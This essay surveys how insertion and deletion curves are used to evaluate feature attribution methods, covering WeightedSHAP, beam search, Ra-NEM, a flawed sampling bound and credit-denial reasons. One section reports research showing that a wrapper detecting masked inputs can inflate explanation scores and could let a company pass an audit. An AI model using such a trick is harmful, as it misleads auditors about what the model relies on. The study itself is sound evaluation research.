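Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method*, object that an inclusion curve tests each feature only with those ranked above it, and an exclusion curve only with those ranked below. Their example is a photograph of a ship. If a classifier is given only two pixels, one of sky and one of water probably reveal more than any two from the hull. With 64 pixels, enough for a rough outline, pixels from the ship are the better choice. The best small set is then not part of the best large one, so a single ranking can't yield both.

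A smaller example shows how this affects the area. Suppose the model assigns "ship" a probability of 0.5 from a patch of sky alone, 0.1 from either half of the outline alone, 0.9 from both halves, and 0.6 from the sky and one half.

| Order | 0 shown | 1 shown | 2 shown | 3 shown | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky, half, half | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | **0.53** |
| Half, half, sky | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

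The order with the larger area is the worse one for anybody who plans to show two patches.

Møller and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. Let $T_n^*$ be the set of $n$ features that gives the highest output. If

$$T_n^* \subset T_{n+1}^* \quad \text{for every } n,$$

then each best set contains the previous one plus one new feature. An order that adds those features one at a time passes through the best set at every size, so its curve is as high as possible everywhere and its area is the largest. They call the condition monotonicity. Additive models satisfy it, but so do some models with interactions. In the three-feature counterexample to the Shapley order, the best single feature is 1 and the best pair is 1 and 3, so the order 1, 3, 2 is best at every size.

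Møller and colleagues concede that monotonicity is probably unrealistic for many real models. They still defend the area because, they argue, any method that draws a single heatmap implicitly assumes an order. But a heatmap can be a useful compromise between sizes without being best at each of them, as the ship example shows. The condition also concerns only the features that remain visible. The "or" model with two redundant pairs satisfies it, up to ties, but still needs a different order for the usual deletion test.

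Qin and colleagues prefer to fix the number of selected features in advance. They measure the classifier's accuracy on images reconstructed from the selected features, and again on images reconstructed from the rest. When two methods select the same number of features, one beats the other only if its accuracy is at least as high on the first set of images and no higher on the second. On MNIST digits, with 24 of 49 squares selected, REAL-X reached 89.0% from the selected squares and 72.8% from the others, while Guided Feature Inversion reached 87.4% and 59.4%. REAL-X selected more informative squares, but Guided Feature Inversion left less information in the rest, so Qin and colleagues would call the two methods incomparable, whereas averaging the two results would have ranked one above the other.

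This test is limited because it ignores the order within the selected group. It also fills in the missing squares with a generative network trained separately for each method, so the result depends partly on what that network can reconstruct.

### Searching for the best area

If a high area required faithfulness, any method that maximised the area would produce faithful attributions. Several methods now maximise the area, so the claim can be tested to some extent.

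WeightedSHAP, by Kwon and Zou, changes the Shapley value as little as possible. Let $\Delta_j(i)$ be the average change in the output when feature $i$ joins a set of $j-1$ others. The Shapley value is the plain average of $\Delta_1(i), \dots, \Delta_d(i)$. WeightedSHAP uses

$$\phi_w(i) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j\,\Delta_j(i), \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j = 1.$$

In their experiments, Kwon and Zou tried 13 sets of weights for WeightedSHAP and kept the one with the smallest area under the recovery error curve. One of the 13 was equal weights, which gives the Shapley value, so WeightedSHAP can't do worse than the Shapley value on that area. Its better score is therefore not evidence that it is more faithful.

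The resulting scores can still describe the model well. In the three-feature counterexample, putting all the weight on $\Delta_3$ gives scores of 1.5, 0.5 and 1, which rank the features in the best order (1, 3, 2). Each score equals the drop in output when only that feature is missing. However, the scores sum to 3 instead of 4.5.

Choosing the weights also involves a trade-off with noise. In the simulation with 100 correlated features, WeightedSHAP scored 0.77, the Shapley value 1.65, and $\Delta_{100}$ alone 1.49. But the changes at the largest set size are the hardest to estimate, and WeightedSHAP's estimation error was 28% higher than the Shapley value's.

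On a real dataset called fraud, the first 14 features in the WeightedSHAP order gave a ROC AUC of 0.995, which the Shapley order never reached. Both curves end at the same point, where every feature is visible, so those 14 features must have given better predictions than the full set. Some of WeightedSHAP's lead may therefore come from errors in the models that make the predictions.

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* uses beam search to look directly for the feature ranking that maximises comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. For a language model on sentences averaging 19 words, the search scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for SHAP and 0.006 for a random ordering. The paper raises the question of why anyone who accepts the metric would still use LIME.

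A search for rankings with a high area could find ones that exploit quirks of the metric or the model. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise it. The paper reports that this worry was largely unfounded. The rankings found by the search also did well on average on other metrics and competitively in tests with a known right answer, and there was no strong evidence that they exploited the model. This is the best evidence that a high area indicates faithfulness, though the main experiments cover one model and short sentences.

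### Training a network on the area

A search has to start again for every input. Møller and colleagues instead train a second network, Ra-NEM, which ranks all the pixels of a new image in one pass. They know of no earlier method that optimises the curves directly, but the beam search had done so in 2022, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains attributions on insertion and deletion too. Each training step works as follows:

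1. Ra-NEM receives the classifier's internal features for an image and returns a score $a_i$ for every pixel.
2. The training program draws a number $k$ at random and adds random noise $g$ to the scores.
3. It keeps the $k$ pixels with the highest noisy scores and replaces the rest with zeros, a blur or random values.
4. It runs the classifier, which stays fixed, on the result and adjusts Ra-NEM to make the original class more probable.

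The loss for one image is

$$\ell(a \mid x, g, k) = -f_c\bigl(\omega(x, \text{top}_k(a+g))\bigr),$$

where $\omega$ keeps the selected pixels and masks the others, and $f_c$ is the probability of the class $c$ that the classifier chose for the whole image. Averaging over a random $k$ gives the average height of the insertion curve, so a lower loss means a larger area.

Selecting the top $k$ pixels makes training difficult, because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the selection unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Møller and colleagues therefore give the classifier the hard selection but compute the gradient as if each pixel had a soft weight, a smooth function of the distance between its score and the cut-off.

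They trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others. The table gives insertion minus deletion for each classifier.

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | **0.607** | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | **0.468** | 0.440 (NEMt) |
| ViT | **0.506** | 0.456 (integrated gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | **0.532** (RISE) |

Ra-NEM came fifth of nine on VGG16, so training a method on the area doesn't guarantee the best area on new images. Møller and colleagues suspect that Ra-NEM sometimes highlights the wrong part of an image because, unlike most of the other methods, it never checks its ranking against the classifier's output for the image it is explaining.

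Ra-NEM's results on other measures are good but less independent than they look. On ResNet-50, zeroing its top-ranked pixels changed the predicted class after an average of 16.8% of the pixels, compared with 24.2% for RISE, but this measure is close to the deletion test. Ra-NEM's rankings also changed least on average when the researchers added slight noise to the image, although two other methods were steadier on ResNet-50 and two on ConvNeXt.

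A third check compares the attributions before and after replacing the classifier's weights with random ones. The average rank correlation was 0.051, and Møller and colleagues conclude that Ra-NEM isn't taking a shortcut such as outlining the object. The test can't support that conclusion, because Ra-NEM works from the classifier's internal features. Random weights would scramble those features, so even a network that only outlined objects would fail to find them.

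Better evidence comes from varying the mask. When Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM for ConvNeXt with random noise as the only replacement, it scored 0.465 on the standard test, which uses a blur and zeros. Training with all three replacements gave 0.468. So the ranking doesn't depend on training with the test's masks, although it could still rely on some way the classifier responds to partial images regardless of the mask.

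### A missing square in the sampling bound

Computing every height of the curve during training would be too slow, so Møller and colleagues estimate the area from a few values of $k$. They bound the error with an inequality that Robert Serfling published in 1974 for sampling without replacement. With $n$ sampled heights out of $d$, they state that the probability of an error above $t$ is at most

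$$2\exp\left(\frac{-2nt^2}{(1-f)(b-a)}\right), \qquad f = \frac{n-1}{d},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest points on the curve. Serfling's inequality has $(b-a)^2$ in the denominator. Bardenet and Maillard (2013), in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*, restate it that way, and *Concentration inequalities on the multislice and for sampling without replacement* (2020) gives the same original form.

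The mistake is harmless for probabilities because their range is at most 1, so squaring it makes it no larger. The printed bound is therefore valid but looser than necessary. With a range of 0.5 and 50,176 pixels, it requires 93 samples to keep the error within 0.1 with 95% probability, while the correct bound requires 47.

Møller and colleagues also allow logits as the measured quantity, but the printed bound can be false for logits. Suppose a curve is 0 at half of its points and 10 at the other half. A single sample always differs from the average by 5, but according to the printed bound, the probability of an error above 4.9 is less than 2%. The reported experiments use probabilities, so this problem doesn't affect them.

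The bound also shows how rough the training signal is. Ra-NEM's training samples six values of $k$ per image, while the bound requires 184 to keep the error within 0.1 on a curve with a range of 1. Training averages out much of this noise over many images, but more samples still help. On ResNet-50, going from one sample to eight raised the score from 0.520 to 0.617.

### Raising the score without changing the explanation

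Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, challenge the premise by changing the model without changing the explanations. They put a wrapper around a text classifier, with a detector trained to distinguish ordinary texts, the top-ranked words alone, and texts without those words. For ordinary texts, the wrapper returns the classifier's own output. It returns a probability of 1 for the label when it detects the top-ranked words alone, and 0 when it detects a text without them.

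The predictions and explanations for ordinary texts therefore stay the same, but the scores change. The table shows comprehensiveness on film reviews when the explanation is the top 10% of the words.

| Explanation | Original classifier | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

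The average gain was 0.59 for comprehensiveness and 0.05 for sufficiency, which had less room to improve. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the gains were 0.63 and 0.20. Randomly chosen words scored higher with the wrapper than LIME did without it.

A high score can accurately reflect how a model behaves on masked inputs without showing how it behaves on real ones. A defender of the metric could say that it worked correctly here, because the wrapped model really does collapse when the random words are missing. But that collapse happens only on masked texts, which no user ever submits, and the model's behaviour on the texts people do submit is unchanged.

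This also explains why the beam search and the wrapper led to such different conclusions about Goodhart's law. The search changed the ranking and kept the model fixed, so it could improve the score only through responses the model already had. The wrapper requires control over the model, so it poses little risk to an outside researcher who compares LIME with SHAP on a published network. But a company that builds both a model and its explanations could use it to pass an audit. Hsia and colleagues tested only one set size, and an attack on a full curve would need a detector that recognises masks of every size.

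Their second experiment needs no control over the model. For each review, they took the classifier's predicted label and selected the review's words most typical of that label in the training data, without checking which words the classifier had used. EVAL-X, the surrogate trained on randomly masked inputs, predicted the right label 61.5% of the time from one such word, 83.7% from ten and 92.4% from 100. The classifier itself was 92.5% accurate on whole reviews. The selected words are real evidence for the label, so EVAL-X isn't wrong to predict it from them. But a method can evidently score highly under a surrogate without looking inside the classifier or testing it on altered inputs.

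### Faithful to which claim?

Shanklin and colleagues dispute the assumption, common to all these cases, that faithfulness is a single property which the area either tracks or misses. A list of scores can be read as several different claims, so they conclude that the general definition does not fully specify faithfulness and that each metric fills in the rest differently.

To make the differences visible, they write a metric as

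$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega; s)\bigr].$$

Here $e$ is the explanation and $s$ is the model's score for the class. The distribution $\nu$ determines which altered inputs $\omega$ the evaluator compares with the original $x$, the rule $\ell$ determines which responses count in the explanation's favour, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results.

| Metric | Altered inputs ($\nu$) | Counts in favour ($\ell$) | Combination ($\mathcal{A}$) |
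|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | A change close to the one the scores predict | Mean |
| AOPC | Top $k$ features replaced | A large drop in the class score | Mean |
| Insertion AUC | Top $k$ features restored to a blurred image | A high class score | Mean |

The attribution affects the insertion AUC only by determining which inputs the evaluator tests. The evaluator judges the response by the same rule for every attribution, so the sizes of the scores have no effect. The scheme excludes remove-and-retrain because it covers only tests of a fixed model.

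Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features to prove that the metrics can contradict each other. The model outputs 20 for the whole input, and removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. With only two features present, it returns 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4. With one feature or none, it returns 0. They compare three attributions by infidelity, and by sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the top two features. The last two columns add the trapezoid areas for the same model to their comparison.

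| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower) | Comprehensiveness (higher) | Insertion area (higher) | Deletion area (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 | 7.5 | **6.0** |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 | **9.0** | 8.0 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** | 8.25 | 7.25 |

Each attribution scores best on at least one measure. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it has the lowest insertion area of the three. So even the claim that a faithful attribution produces steep curves is true only under some definitions of "faithful".

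Metrics could disagree because researchers have rival concepts of faithfulness, because they apply one concept to different claims, or because they measure the same claim with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the second reason, since all the metrics they analyse check a claim against the model's outputs. If they are right, looking for the most accurate metric is a mistake, and an evaluator should ask which claim the explanation must support in use. They allow exceptions. For instance, the choice of baseline can be part of the claim in one setting and a source of measurement error in another.

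### Reasons for a credit denial

Shanklin and colleagues apply this to a case where the law fixes what the attribution is used for. A US lender that turns down an applicant must state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed finding these reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, using Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and naming the factors with the largest shares.

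Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect alone. A missed payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so a notice that gives the top two reasons names the missed payment and the inquiries. But correcting the credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

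Different orders give the best insertion and deletion areas here. The Shapley order has the best possible insertion area, 4.69, measured from the reference applicant's score. Ranking credit use first, then the missed payment, the inquiries and the credit history, lowers the insertion area to 3.31 but improves the deletion area from 3.81 to 3.19, the best possible. An order gets a better insertion area by putting first the reasons that account for most of the denial on their own, and a better deletion area by putting first those whose correction would help most.

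By law, a lender needn't explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so the sizes of the scores don't matter. A notice lists a fixed number of reasons, so one point on the curve matters more than the area under it. The official guidance gives, as one example, a comparison with applicants at or just above the passing score, which supports using a reference profile near the threshold. The bank's researchers allow such a profile, although their illustration uses a much stronger applicant.

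How to treat joint effects remains open. One purpose of the notices is to help applicants find errors and improve their record, which counts against splitting a joint effect into shares too small to mention. But ranking factors by what each would change alone fails when either of two problems is enough for the full penalty. Correcting just one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a replacement rule.

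### Definition or evidence

One response to these difficulties is to treat the area as the definition of a good ranking. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* points out that definitions and evaluations are interchangeable, because any metric defines an explainer (the one that maximises it) and any explainer defines a metric (closeness to its output). Møller and colleagues similarly hold that if the kind of faithfulness the curves measure is desirable, then optimising the curves is the principled approach.

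This position is coherent and practical. It replaces a vague aim with an answerable question: which order restores this model's output fastest, with this mask, on average over all set sizes? Someone who wants to know exactly that should use a search or Ra-NEM, and needn't worry about Goodhart's law, because the score is itself the target. But anyone who takes this position must also accept that two masks define two different kinds of good ranking, and that random words become a good explanation once someone has wrapped the model.

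Most people who report an area want to know what the model relies on when it processes real inputs. The area is evidence of this, but it can mislead. If nobody designed or tuned the method with the curves in mind, a high area is some sign that its scores reflect the model. If the method was trained to optimize the area, a high area mostly shows that the training worked, and evidence of faithfulness has to come from elsewhere. For Ra-NEM, a test with a planted telltale feature would be more informative than another insertion curve.
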